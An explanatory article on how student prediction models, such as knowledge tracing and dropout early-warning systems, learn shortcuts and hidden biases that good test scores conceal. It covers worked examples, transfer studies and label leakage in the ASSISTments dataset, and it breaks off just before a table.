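# Spurious correlations and hidden data biases in student prediction models, and why teachers cannot see them

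## What student prediction models do and what counts as a shortcut

Student prediction models are computer programs that use records of what students have done to estimate what they will do next, such as whether they will answer a question correctly, fail a course or leave college before finishing. Developers fit the models to past records, most of which are interaction data, the time-stamped records a learning system keeps when students answer questions, click, log in or hand in work. Schools and colleges use the estimates to decide which students to call or give more practice.

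Student prediction models fall into two main families. Knowledge tracing runs inside tutoring software and follows one student through a series of exercises. Early warning systems cover a course or a whole institution and score students for their risk of failing or dropping out. A model in either family can predict well for a poor reason, such as a quirk of the dataset, the difficulty of a question or the neighbourhood a student lives in. The teacher sees only the result, as a number, a colour or a name on a list.

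### Knowledge tracing

A tutoring system records each question a student answers and whether the answer was right. *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (Gervet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) defines the prediction task as estimating the probability that the student will answer the next question correctly, given that question and the student's previous answers. The software uses this estimate to pick exercises or decide when a student may move on.

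Tutoring software often displays its estimate of what a student knows. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes tutors with a "Skill Meter" that has one bar for each rule of algebra or programming. The shading shows the probability that the student knows the rule, and a checkmark appears at mastery. MATHia, a current mathematics program from Carnegie Learning, uses rings that turn from blue to green. The company tells students that a ring shows a prediction of whether they could demonstrate the skill again, rather than their percentage of correct answers. Carnegie Learning's *Data-Driven Instruction* guide describes a report for teachers that has a "Remediation Suggested" column for each skill and shows groups of students who are proficient or nearly so.

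The classic method is Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), from the 1990s. It treats each skill as either learned or unlearned and describes it with four probabilities: that a student knows the skill at the start (initial knowledge), that a student picks it up at any one practice opportunity (learning, T), that a student without the skill answers correctly anyway (guess, G), and that a student with the skill makes a mistake (slip, S). Developers fit these four numbers in advance to the answers of earlier students. If p is the current probability that the student knows the skill, a correct answer changes it in two steps:

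p′ = p(1 − S) / [p(1 − S) + (1 − p)G]

new p = p′ + (1 − p′)T

The top line updates the estimate based on the student's answer, and the bottom line adds the chance that the student learned something from the attempt. With initial knowledge of 0.30, learning 0.10, guess 0.20 and slip 0.10, one correct answer raises the estimate to 0.69, while one wrong answer lowers it to 0.15. Three correct answers in a row raise it to 0.98, past the 0.95 that Corbett and his colleagues' tutors required for mastery. Anyone with a calculator can check these figures. But the basic method uses only one guess rate and one slip rate per skill, so an easy question counts for as much as a hard one.

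Deep knowledge tracing drops the four parameters. In the first such model, DKT, which Piech, Bassen and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing*, introduced, a neural network carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from one answer to the next. In their experiments the list had 200 entries. In its simplest form the network computes

h(t) = tanh(A·x(t) + B·h(t−1) + b)

y(t) = σ(C·h(t) + c)

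where x(t) encodes the latest question and whether the answer was right, h(t) is the hidden state, and y(t) contains a predicted probability of success for every question in the system. The function σ squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights A, B and C and the offsets b and c until the predictions fit the recorded answers. Nobody assigns any of the 200 numbers a meaning such as "can add fractions", and in general none of them has one.

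A deep model does not produce a mastery bar by itself. Scruggs, Baker and McLaren (2019), in *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing*, point out that DKT predicts correct answers but does not estimate knowledge. They built an estimate by averaging the predicted probabilities over all the items a student had answered on a skill, then compared it with a separate test taken by 598 sixth-graders who had practised decimals. For putting decimals in order, the DKT averages correlated with test scores at 0.71, against 0.44 for BKT's usual estimate. For completing a sequence of decimals, the correlations were only 0.34 and 0.28. Some of the improvement came from the averaging, which also raised BKT's 0.44 to 0.65. Still, the results suggest that a deep model's predictions contain some information about knowledge, though how much differs from skill to skill.

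Among later deep models, DKVMN stores concepts in one table and the student's mastery of them in another. SAKT weights past answers by their relevance to the next question instead of keeping a running summary. AKT, which *DeepTutor* (2026) lists among the attention-based models, also gives less weight to older answers. Newer, deeper models are not always more accurate. Across nine datasets, Gervet and his co-authors found DKT ahead on five and a carefully built logistic regression, a much simpler method, ahead on four.

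### Early warning systems

Early warning systems estimate the probability that a student will fail or withdraw. According to *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025), they usually use logistic regression, gradient boosting or random forests, and staff receive the results through dashboards and alerts. Some products show the probability as a coloured risk label, as Wisconsin's statewide system for public schools does, and others turn it into a list of names. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) instead proposes a curve for each student, so that advisers can see in which week the risk peaks.

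Student prediction models differ more in their inputs than in their displays. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026) found that the strongest predictors were clicks in the first four weeks and the number of weeks a student was active. Demographic background and earlier qualifications mattered less. The paper suggests scoring every student at the end of week four and having a tutor contact each one whose predicted risk is above 0.30.

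Other systems do use students' backgrounds. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes two composite students, based on fieldwork at a public college in Ontario and patterns in 168,550 of its student records. The first is managing well, but an adviser's dashboard flags her early in the autumn term, largely because of her postal code, her funding source and her status as the first in her family to attend college. The second is an international student who is struggling with coursework in his third language. Past international students completed at high rates, so the model rates him as likely to succeed and does not flag him.

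### Training data, test data and AUC

Developers fit a model on one part of their records, the training data, and judge it on another part they held back, the test data. In knowledge tracing, they usually split the records by student, so that no student's answers appear in both parts. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, trained on answers from 12,800 students of an online learning platform and tested on answers from 1,600 others to the same questions.

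Plain accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is easy to misread. In that test set, 66.5% of the answers were right, so a program that predicts "right" every time is 66.5% accurate. Bhattacharyya and her co-authors report the same figure for a baseline that uses each question's average success rate and ignores the student. Their best model reached 72.8%.

Researchers therefore usually report the AUC ("area under the curve"). The curve plots the share of positive cases, such as dropouts, that a model correctly flags against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gave risks of 0.8 and 0.4 to two students who later dropped out, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 to three who stayed. The dropout has the higher score in five of the six possible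 pairs of one dropout and one stayer, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A fairness measure called ABROCA compares the curves for different groups of students.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a limitation that Gervet and colleagues stress. A model with an excellent AUC can therefore still flag the wrong number of students for an adviser. Halving all five scores, for example, leaves the AUC at 0.83, but a rule that flags everyone above 0.30 then flags one student instead of three.

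### Two meanings of "spurious"

In ordinary statistics a spurious correlation is one that is not causal: two things move together by chance, or because some third thing drives both. Machine-learning researchers mostly mean something else. The definition in Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, comes from work on choosing optimisation software, yet it fits students without alteration. Split a model's inputs into core features and some further feature z, and let y be the outcome. Then z is spurious if

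in training: P(y | core, z) ≠ P(y | core)

in deployment: P(y | core, z) = P(y | core)

In the training data, z adds information about the outcome beyond what the core features give, but it adds none where the model is used. A model that relies on z has learned a shortcut.

In a hypothetical statistics course, the evening section had an unusually harsh marker last year. Among students with the same quiz scores and attendance, 40% failed in the evening section and 20% in the daytime section. A model trained on that year's data will add to a student's predicted risk of failing if they are in the evening section. This year one lecturer marks everyone, and students with equal quiz scores fail at the same rate in both sections, but the model still flags evening students as higher risk.

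Family income is a different problem. Its link to dropping out may hold next year and at a nearby college, in which case the link is not formally spurious. The objection is that income does not measure learning. People often confuse these two objections, and the research literature is no more consistent. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) sorted 287 papers by their reasons for objecting to a correlation. In 44% of the papers, the reason was that the correlation would not hold in new data, and in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task. Social harm was a reason in 28%, and some papers gave several reasons. Only 4% relied on a causal definition. Bell and Wang also show why lack of causation alone is a weak objection. The brightness of the night sky does not cause tides, but the moon drives both, so brightness predicts tides fairly well.

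Question difficulty is the most important example for knowledge tracing. Piech and his co-authors tested a baseline that gave every student the same prediction for an exercise, based only on that exercise's overall success rate. On data from Khan Academy, an online teaching site, it reached an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.68 for BKT and 0.85 for DKT. Guessing scores 0.5, so a method with no information about the individual student achieved most of BKT's improvement over guessing. Relying on difficulty is fine for predicting the next answer, because hard questions get more wrong answers and will next year too. But if someone reads the prediction as mastery, the same student looks stronger when working on easy exercises than on hard ones.

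Income can be defended on similar grounds. A college that only wants to send help where dropping out is most likely might reasonably use it. But McConvey and her co-authors cite research showing that the likelihood of dropping out is a poor guide to who needs help, and in their example, confusing the two led to an unneeded flag for a first-generation student. Whether income is a shortcut depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Here, "shortcut" covers both complaints and means any feature or pattern that lets a model predict well without capturing what it is meant to measure.

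The two problems call for different evidence. Trying the model on another year or another school can expose its reliance on a harsh marker, but not on income or question difficulty, because those still predict the outcome there. To catch those, somebody has to find out what the model relies on and then judge whether it should. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) reached a related conclusion about language data. Nearly every input feature in such data correlates with the label to some degree, and it takes knowledge of the subject to say which correlations are a threat.

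### Where hidden bias comes from, and why the output does not reveal it

A model can pick up a shortcut from several places in the data:

- Recording errors: duplicate or mislabelled rows, which researchers have found in public knowledge tracing data, create patterns that exist only in the file.
- Who is in the data: a group with few records has little weight in the fitting, so the majority's patterns stand in for its own.
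- How the outcome is defined: "did not re-enrol" counts a student who transferred to a better college as a dropout.
- Proxies: a postal code carries information about income, so deleting the income column does not delete income.

The dashboard shows none of this. A mastery bar at 96% looks the same whether the student solved three hard problems or three easy ones, and a risk of 0.7 looks the same whether it came from missed assignments or from an address. The model combines many inputs into one number, and nobody can work out what they were from the number alone. Waiting to see whether the predictions come true is of limited help, because a shortcut that works is right most of the time. When the model wrongly passes over a student, that student never appears on the list, so nothing prompts the adviser to notice the mistake.

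Under the purchasing contracts that McConvey and colleagues describe, the vendor chooses the features, the training data and the definition of the outcome, and the college cannot inspect or change those choices. The college's own data scientists, who built models on an automated platform, told researchers that they could see little of what it did.

Process-level inspection would settle the matter. It examines which inputs and internal steps produce a prediction, instead of only checking whether predictions turn out right. Bell and Wang retell a well-known medical case that shows the difference. Researchers had trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. When they mapped which parts of the images drove its predictions, they found it responding to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Token positions differed slightly between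 hospitals, and so did pneumonia rates.

This kind of inspection is nearly trivial with BKT, because the four parameters and the string of answers fully explain its predictions. With a deep model it is a research task. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* that deep models are also more exposed to spurious patterns, because they lack BKT's built-in assumptions about how learning proceeds. However, they are promoting a rival design that restores such assumptions, and BKT's failure to account for question difficulty shows that built-in assumptions can mislead too. Their case that deep models are opaque is stronger. The common remedy for opacity is a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method such as SHAP or LIME estimates after training how much each input mattered. But Hooshyar, Šír and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards responsible AI for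 education* that this estimate may not match what the model computes.

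## Why good test accuracy does not rule out a shortcut

A model's test data almost always come from the same school and year as its training data, so any quirk of that school or year appears in both. A model that relies on the quirk will be right about the test students for the same bad reason it was right about the training students.

In an invented course of 1,000 students, 600 work on laptops, and 80% of them pass. The other 400 use phones, and only 30% of them pass, because most of them are in a section with a stricter marker. In total 600 students pass, so a program that predicts a pass for everyone is right 60% of the time. The rule "laptop passes, phone fails" is right for 480 laptop users and 280 phone users, or 76% of the class. If the developer trains on 800 of the students and holds back a random 200, the rule will score about 76% on those too. A larger sample would only make that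 estimate more precise.

The next year the college marks everyone in the same way, and 60% of each group pass. With the same mix of devices, the rule is right for 360 laptop users and 160 phone users, or 52% of the class. Predicting a pass for everyone would be right for 60%. The rule's AUC drops from 0.75 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. A developer might have spotted the problem in the first year by comparing phone and laptop users within each section, but had no reason to check from the test score alone.

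### Why training favours simple and common patterns

A real model would also have quiz marks and attendance, but it may still rely on the device, partly because of simplicity bias: models tend to learn easy patterns first during training and keep relying on them. Most of the theory comes from image recognition, where the usual example is a model that recognises boats by the blue water behind them.

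Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, worked out the mathematics for a stripped-down neural network. They separated what the network learns into distinct patterns, each with its own learning speed k. After training for a time t, the share of the original error that remains on a pattern is

remaining share = e^(−kt)

Suppose k, the rate at which training removes error, is ten times larger for a shortcut than for a more useful pattern. When training has removed 90% of the error on the shortcut, it has removed only about 21% of the error on the useful pattern. Lim and her co-authors show that k is larger for patterns found in a large share of the training examples, so a model learns a shortcut faster when the shortcut fits most students.

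Longer training does not fully undo this. In the simplest case they analyse, the weight that a group's pattern ends up with is

w = πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the group's share of the training data, m is how far the group's centre lies from zero, and v is the average variation within groups. With m and v both equal to 1, a group that makes up 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and a group that makes up 10% gets 0.09. If v is only 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91, which is nearly equal. So the majority's pattern dominates because examples within a group differ from one another, and students certainly do.

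The same paper tests the theory on sets of pictures such as Waterbirds, in which 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. The shortcut features predicted the correct label less well than the features the researchers wanted the network to use, but they were easier to learn, so a network can come to rely on a shortcut even when it is the weaker predictor. None of these experiments used student records, so the argument applies to student models only by analogy, though the mathematics does not depend on the inputs being pictures.

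### When relying on a spurious feature lowers test error

Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that, under certain conditions, the version of a model with the lowest test error relies on a spurious feature.

They split the inputs into core features x and spurious features z. The outcome y depends only on x, plus some noise, but z is correlated with x. Once x is known, z adds no information about y, even in the training data. There is therefore less to gain from the shortcut here than in the invented course, where the device (phone or laptop) did add information in the first year because of the marker.

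The model is a ridge regression, which chooses its weights to minimise

average squared error + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

The second term is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. Developers add such penalties because a model with many inputs and limited data otherwise fits the noise in its training records. To measure reliance on z, Bombari and Mondelli swap a case's core features for those of an unrelated case, x̃, and leave z alone:

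C = Cov(f(x̃, z), y)

If the model f ignores z, its output now has nothing to do with the original outcome, and C is zero.

With no penalty, and more training examples than inputs, C is zero on average. As λ rises from zero, test error falls at first because the penalty limits how much the model fits noise, but C also rises. If there is enough data for the number of inputs, and the core features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the λ with the lowest test error is always in the range where C is positive and still rising.

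An example with two inputs shows how a penalty on large weights can make a regression rely on a shortcut. Suppose that, of everything the system records, only quiz average affects a student's exam mark, and that hours logged in has a correlation of 0.8 with quiz average. All three variables are standardized. With unlimited data and no penalty, the regression gives quiz average a weight of 1 and hours a weight of 0. With a penalty strength λ of 0.1, the weights are 0.81 and 0.14, and with λ at 0.5 they are 0.53 and 0.25. Two moderate weights incur a smaller penalty than one large one, so the regression shifts some weight to hours, which partly substitutes for quiz average. As a result, a student who leaves the page open overnight gets a higher predicted mark.

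Removing the penalty does not stop a neural network from relying on a shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli prove that one kind of very wide network behaves like ridge regression with a penalty even when the developer sets none. When they trained an ordinary two-layer network on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, it relied on colour and background even with almost no penalty. In experiments with regression and the wide network, they also made the photographs' backgrounds harder to learn, and reliance on the background fell while test error rose.

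The benefit disappears once z is no longer correlated with x. If C is 0.6, the mean squared error is then at least 0.4, compared with an error of 1 from always predicting the average.

Testing a model on held-out data from the same school cannot expose this kind of shortcut, because the shortcut works on that data too. A vendor that tries twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best held-out score may be selecting for the shortcut.

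Pooling several years of records is of limited help if the developer then splits them at random. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025), which sets out a framework for preparing dropout data, warns against mixing cohorts that studied under different policies, because a model can infer the outcome from the policy period. Suppose a college relaxed its rules on retaking exams in 2022 and dropout fell. A model trained on a random 80% of the students who entered between 2019 and 2024 can learn that entering in 2022 or later means low risk, and this pattern will also hold in the remaining 20%. The pattern will not help predict dropout among the 2025 entrants if the rules have changed again.

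### When past help changes the outcome

Shortcuts can also get into the records through what a college did with its earlier predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced the term "performative" for predictions that influence the outcome they are meant to predict. Early warning systems are designed to have this effect. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, point out that if a school correctly identifies high-risk students and successfully helps them, they graduate, and the predictions look wrong.

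Retraining a model on the outcomes of students who received help makes it worse at measuring risk, because the label "passed" now reflects both the student's situation and the help. Suppose 60% of students with low attendance would fail without help. The first model learns this, the college phones everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%, and only 25% of the low-attendance group fail. A model retrained on that year's data learns that low attendance means a 25% risk, which is below the cut-off, so the college doesn't phone these students and 60% fail. A test on held-out students from the year of the phone calls would have confirmed the 25% figure, because the college phoned them too.

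The next retraining brings the estimate back to 60%, and the cycle starts again. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that repeated retraining can make the estimate alternate between two values even when help increases smoothly with the score, rather than starting at a sharp cut-off. The estimate can also settle at a value that accounts for the help the score prompts. The first model estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome given the inputs. The retrained model estimates E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)], the same expectation when staff are acting on the old score ρ₀. The new estimate therefore describes a situation that ends when the old score is withdrawn.

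In one medical example, a risk score shows that a drug makes emergency admission more likely, and doctors take high-risk patients off it. A new score, fitted to the prescriptions patients had before this change and their admissions after it, then underestimates the drug's danger. Under these conditions, a better fitting method can also produce worse measured performance, so an organisation might reject an improved model because of its test results.

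One remedy they discuss is a hold-out group of students whose scores nobody acts on. For a college, that means not phoning some students it believes are about to fail. Kim and Perdomo propose predicting a student's outcome separately under each possible decision, but their method needs data in which decisions were assigned at random. Neither paper reports how large the effect is in schools. It presumably depends on how well the help works, since phone calls that don't change students' outcomes don't distort the labels.

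### Moving a model to another course or university

An ordinary test is weak because its data come from the same source as the training data. A natural remedy is to test the model on data from a different source, but such transfer tests are less common than they should be. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Centered Early Prediction Models for Academic Performance in Real-World Contexts*, reviewed earlier work on predicting students' grades and found only one study that had trained a model on one term and tested it on another.

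The most detailed cross-course test is by Moreno-Marcos, Muñoz-Merino and Delgado Kloos, in *Improving generalizability of predictive models through course-related variables*, who used 16 small online courses that a Spanish university ran alongside its classroom teaching. They trained a random forest on 15 of the courses, using data up to week 8 of 16, and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each course. The inputs described how students watched videos, attempted exercises and visited the platform. There were three outcomes to predict:

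| Outcome | AUC across the 15 training courses | Left-out courses where AUC fell by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, defined as two weeks in a row without activity | 0.75–0.79 | 40% |
| Dropout, defined as completing less than 75% of activities | 0.92–0.94 | 18% |
| Success, defined as an average grade of at least 5 out of 10 | 0.93–0.95 | 17% |

The percentages leave out courses where every student had the same outcome, because AUC is undefined there. The 40% may be slightly low, since the individual course results show seven such drops in 15 courses, or 47%. In one course the AUC for inactivity was 0.40, so the model ranked students worse than guessing would have. But the AUC also rose by more than 0.1 in three courses. The average over many courses was therefore a poor predictor of the result in any one course, which could be higher or lower.

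The researchers then added facts about the courses, such as the number of exercises, the number of videos and their average length. This raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.04 on average, and by 0.07 to 0.08 in the early weeks, when there was little student activity. They report the gain only for the global models, not for each course, so we cannot tell how much of the loss in the worst courses was recovered. The gain may also come from a shortcut like the laptop rule, with courses in place of devices. With only 16 courses, video length and exercise counts nearly identify each course, and a model that can identify the course can learn its dropout rate. Course facts alone, with no information about any student, gave a fair AUC.

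Course design probably explains part of the drop. Some of these online courses may have counted towards the final grade, while others may have been optional support material, and Moreno-Marcos and colleagues did not know which ones were graded. Two weeks of inactivity is worrying in a graded course but normal in an optional one. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis, found a similar contrast between two large online courses. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of passing students and the share of failing students that a model gets right, for which guessing scores 50%. Early in the course, the best models reached 83.1% in the course with quizzes and 59.5% in the one with only videos, which gave the model much less information.

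Models sometimes transfer without a drop in performance. *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (2023) tested university dropout models across institutions. Combining the votes of models from other universities, without any training on local data, gave results statistically indistinguishable from a local model's. Differences in performance between groups of students did not change either. This is good evidence against shortcuts specific to one campus, but not against reliance on something like income, which may predict dropout on every campus. The paper acknowledges that each institution's data may contain its own biases.

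### Moving a model to another year

Three things can change between one year's data and the next, and Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, define them by which probability moves. X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome:

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. More students study at night, but studying at night means what it always meant.
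- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not. More students fail, but those who fail behave as failing students did before.
- Concept drift: P(Y | X) changes and P(X) does not. Students behave as before, but the same behaviour now leads to a different result.

Concept drift is the most damaging of these because it changes P(Y | X), which is what a prediction model estimates. Some researchers use the term more loosely for any change in the data.

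Lee and his co-authors followed knowledge tracing models over five school years, from 2019–20 to 2023–24, on one online learning platform. From each year they drew ten random samples of 50,000 assignments, where an assignment is one student working through one problem set. They trained each model on one sample, tested it on the other nine from the same year, and then tested it on a sample from every later year. The models were BKT, DKT, two versions of SAKT and PFA, a logistic regression that counts a student's past right and wrong answers on each skill. A straight-line fit to the results gives the following estimates:

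| Model | Adjustable parameters | AUC in the training year | AUC lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BKT | 2,012 | 0.84 | 0.010 |
| PFA | 1,208 | 0.73 | 0.015 |
| DKT | 734,026 | 0.74 | 0.020 |
| SAKT, with skills as input | 262,982 | 0.88 | 0.028 |
| SAKT, with individual exercises as input | 12,400,658 | 0.92 | 0.049 |

The exercise-level version of SAKT would have scored highest in any ordinary comparison. Its score starts 0.08 above BKT's, but is estimated to fall level with it after two years and 0.08 below it after four. (BKT also scored higher than DKT here, the reverse of what Piech and his co-authors found on Khan Academy data, so the absolute scores depend a good deal on the dataset and the implementation.) Lee and colleagues suggest that a deeper model may suit platforms that refit it every two or three years, and a simpler one may suit those that don't.

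SAKT may have learned shortcuts. The number of parameters alone does not explain how the models aged, since DKT has more of them than the skill-level SAKT and aged better. Lee and his co-authors suspect the attention mechanism, which lets SAKT use links between answers far apart in a student's history. Such links may depend on the order in which a curriculum teaches its skills, and would become unreliable when that order changes. Relying on them would count as a shortcut in the sense used here. However, this explanation is a guess, and the students changed too. The platform's data covered 437,500 students in 2020–21 and 50,896 in 2023–24, and the share of correct answers fell from 72.8% in the first year to 66.0% in the last.

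Tiukhova, Vemuri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Learning Analytics*, tested whether models stay accurate from year to year and whether they keep relying on the same features. They studied two much smaller courses, Accountancy and Global Economics, over three academic years from 2018–19 to 2020–21. Both were compulsory first-year courses at a Belgian university, each with about 700 students a year. The researchers described each student's activity on the course website with 16 features and trained eight kinds of model to predict who would pass the exam.

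The distributions of the inputs changed more than the models' accuracy did. In Accountancy, 10 of the 16 features changed significantly between the autumn terms of 2018–19 and 2019–20, although both came before the pandemic. Between 2019–20 and 2020–21, when teaching went online, 14 changed. Most of the Accountancy models did about as well on the 2019–20 students as on those from the year before. After the switch to online teaching, retraining on the new year's data significantly improved five of the eight Accountancy models. In Global Economics, most models showed no significant change in either period. However, each test fold held only about 70 students, so a moderate drop could easily have gone unnoticed.

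The features behind the predictions changed more than the accuracy did. Tiukhova and colleagues ranked the features by importance with SHAP and compared each model's top eight before and after retraining. With 16 features in total, two random lists of eight would share half their features on average, so the baseline is 50%. In Global Economics, between 2018–19 and 2019–20, the lists for a support vector machine, a common type of model, agreed on 68%. In Accountancy, after the switch to online teaching, the lists for a gradient boosting model agreed on 54%, barely above chance. Some of this change is noise, because overlapping features can swap places with little consequence. Still, a college that watched only the accuracy of its Global Economics model would not have known that the retrained version relied on some different features. Only the total time a student spent in sessions on the website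 stayed in the top eight for all eight kinds of model, in both courses and both periods, and that stability does not make it a measure of learning.

In *Evaluation of early student performance prediction given concept drift*, Sonnleitner, Madou and colleagues (2025) compared simple and complex models for predicting student performance, using data that spanned the change in study habits during Covid-19. LASSO, a regression with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero, outperformed several machine-learning models. A linear regression with only two hand-built features was more accurate than commonly used complex models with large feature sets, and was less prone to predicting consistently too high or too low.

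This fits the idea that every additional input is one more thing that can go stale, but it does not mean that a penalty or a short list of inputs guards against shortcuts. Ridge regression spreads weight over correlated inputs, as the quiz example showed, while LASSO tends to keep one of them and drop the rest, and it may keep the wrong one. Even a model with a single input can rely on a shortcut, as the laptop rule did.

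### Why a drop does not prove there was a shortcut

A model's accuracy can fall because it relied on a shortcut or because students started to learn differently. When a course moves online, a student who used to study in the library may download everything on Monday and not appear in the logs again until Friday. Regular logins were a reasonable sign of steady work before the move and are a worse one after it. A model that relied on logins before the move was therefore not using a shortcut, even if its accuracy fell afterward.

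AUC can fall from one course to another even when the model estimates every student's risk correctly in both. Suppose half the students in one course have a 10% risk of failing and the other half have a 90% risk. A model that gives each student the correct risk has an AUC of 0.90. If the two halves of a second course have risks of 40% and 60%, and the model is again correct, its AUC is only 0.60, because students with similar risks are harder to rank. Such a drop could occur in a selective programme simply because it admits similar students. If staff act on the predictions, effective help will also lower the model's apparent accuracy, because some students predicted to fail will pass.

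Telling these cases apart requires knowing what changed. In the invented course, the change in marking fully explains why the laptop rule failed, and comparing pass rates by section would confirm this. Real transfer studies rarely have that information. Lee and his co-authors say their method cannot describe how students' responses changed over the five years or what caused the change. As one next step, they propose examining the attention weights inside the SAKT models to find out which parts of a student's history the predictions depended on.

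## Errors and imbalances found in knowledge tracing datasets

Researchers can sometimes expose a shortcut by re-examining the data the model learned from, without needing data from a second school or a later year. Most knowledge tracing research uses a handful of public datasets, so a fault in one can affect many papers. The best-known case is a file from ASSISTments, a free online tutor for school mathematics, covering the 2009–10 school year. Piech and his co-authors reported an AUC of 0.86 for DKT on this file, compared with 0.67 for BKT.

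### Duplicate rows in ASSISTments

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Going Deeper with Deep Knowledge Tracing*, found that 123,778 of the file's 525,535 rows were duplicates. Another 73,466 rows were scaffolding questions, the smaller steps the tutor gives a student who has trouble with the main problem. A problem that needed several skills also appeared once for each skill tag, with the same answer every time.

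A duplicate is easy to predict if it directly follows the original, because the model has just received the answer as input. Suppose a model predicts 75% of genuine answers correctly and learns to copy the previous answer whenever a row repeats. Duplicates make up nearly a quarter of this file, so the model's measured accuracy would be about 81%, although it predicts genuine answers no better than before.

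BKT cannot learn to copy in this way, but duplicates also distort its estimates. In the earlier example, one correct answer raised the estimate to 0.69. A duplicate of that answer would raise it to 0.92, and a third copy would take it past the mastery threshold.

After Xiong and colleagues removed the duplicates and the scaffolding rows, DKT's AUC was about 0.82. It fell to about 0.75 when they also merged each combination of tags into a single skill, so that every problem took up one row. On the same data, DKT was still well ahead of BKT (about 0.63) but barely ahead of PFA (about 0.73), a much simpler logistic regression model.

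In *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016) found that the original DKT paper had probably understated BKT's performance. When they ran BKT on the ASSISTments data, it had an AUC of 0.73 instead of 0.67. They could get close to the lower figure by computing an AUC for each skill and averaging the results, whereas the DKT code computed a single AUC from all the predictions. A pooled AUC is usually higher because it also reflects how well a model separates harder skills from easier ones. By their calculation, this difference in method accounted for 31.6% of the reported gap between DKT and BKT.

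When Khajah and colleagues also allowed BKT to forget, so that a student could go from knowing a skill to not knowing it, its AUC rose to 0.83. They took this as evidence that recent answers matter more than old ones. But they used the original paper's split of the ASSISTments data and don't mention removing duplicates. Forgetting gives more weight to the latest answer, which also makes repeated rows easier to predict, so some of the gain may have come from the duplicates. Forgetting and their other extensions helped BKT much less on two other datasets, one from a college engineering course and one from Spanish lessons, where the AUCs of the fully extended BKT and DKT were within 0.01 of each other.

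ASSISTments has since published a corrected file, and the 0.86 is now mainly of historical interest. The repeated tags have remained a problem for longer because repeating them is a normal way of preparing data, not a recording error.

### Label leakage between skill tags

A tutoring system may have hundreds of thousands of questions but only a few hundred skills. Most questions then have too few answers for a model to learn much about them, so developers often replace each question with its skill tags. Take the question "4 − 2 + 3 = ?", with the tags subtraction (A) and addition (B), and a student who gets it wrong:

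1. The student gives one answer, and the system records it as wrong.
2. The preparation step turns this record into two rows, "A, wrong" and "B, wrong".
3. The model predicts the result in row A from the student's earlier answers, as intended.
4. The model then predicts the result in row B. Row A is now part of the student's history, so the model can see that the result was "wrong".
5. Two rows from the same question always have the same result. Copying row A into row B is therefore right every time.

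If every question has two tags and the dataset repeats the student's result in a separate row for each tag, a model can copy the result from the first row to the second. A model that predicts 70% of the first rows correctly and copies the rest then has a measured accuracy of 85%. In a real lesson, the system needs its prediction before the student answers, so there is no first row to copy.

DKT does not even see which question a row belongs to, but it can work this out from tags that often occur together. Badran and Preisach (2024), in *KTbench*, and in their later papers, trace the problem to this ability. For two rows in a student's history,

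P(results match | history) ≥ P(same question | history)

because rows from the same question match with certainty. If addition straight after subtraction means "same question" 90% of the time, copying is right at least 90% of the time, and the model has little reason to learn from anything else. BKT is safe from this kind of leakage because it treats each skill separately and never uses an answer on subtraction to predict one on addition.

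Liu et al. (2022), in *pyKT*, a software library for comparing deep knowledge tracing models, warned that the wrong evaluation setting can leak labels and inflate scores. The leak can occur when a single question is expanded into several rows of data. In one-by-one evaluation, the model is given the student's result on the question's first row before it predicts the second. All-in-one evaluation predicts each row independently, using only what the student did before the question, and then combines the predictions, usually by averaging them. Only all-in-one evaluation matches a real lesson. When Liu et al. ran many published models under common conditions, most improved very little on the original DKT.

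All-in-one evaluation removes the inflation from the final score, but the model has still learned to copy during training. To test how much harm this does, Badran and Preisach built an artificial version of the ASSISTments data for their 2025 paper, *Addressing Label Leakage in Knowledge Tracing Models*, replacing every original tag with two identical tags. The students, questions and answers stay the same and the extra tags add no information, but every question now has at least two rows, so the model can copy.

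Their preferred remedy is a mask label, a third value alongside "right" and "wrong" that means "hidden". The example question becomes "A, hidden" followed by "B, wrong". The model sees that the question involves subtraction, but it does not see the result until it has made its last prediction for the question. The AUCs below all come from tests that prevent copying:

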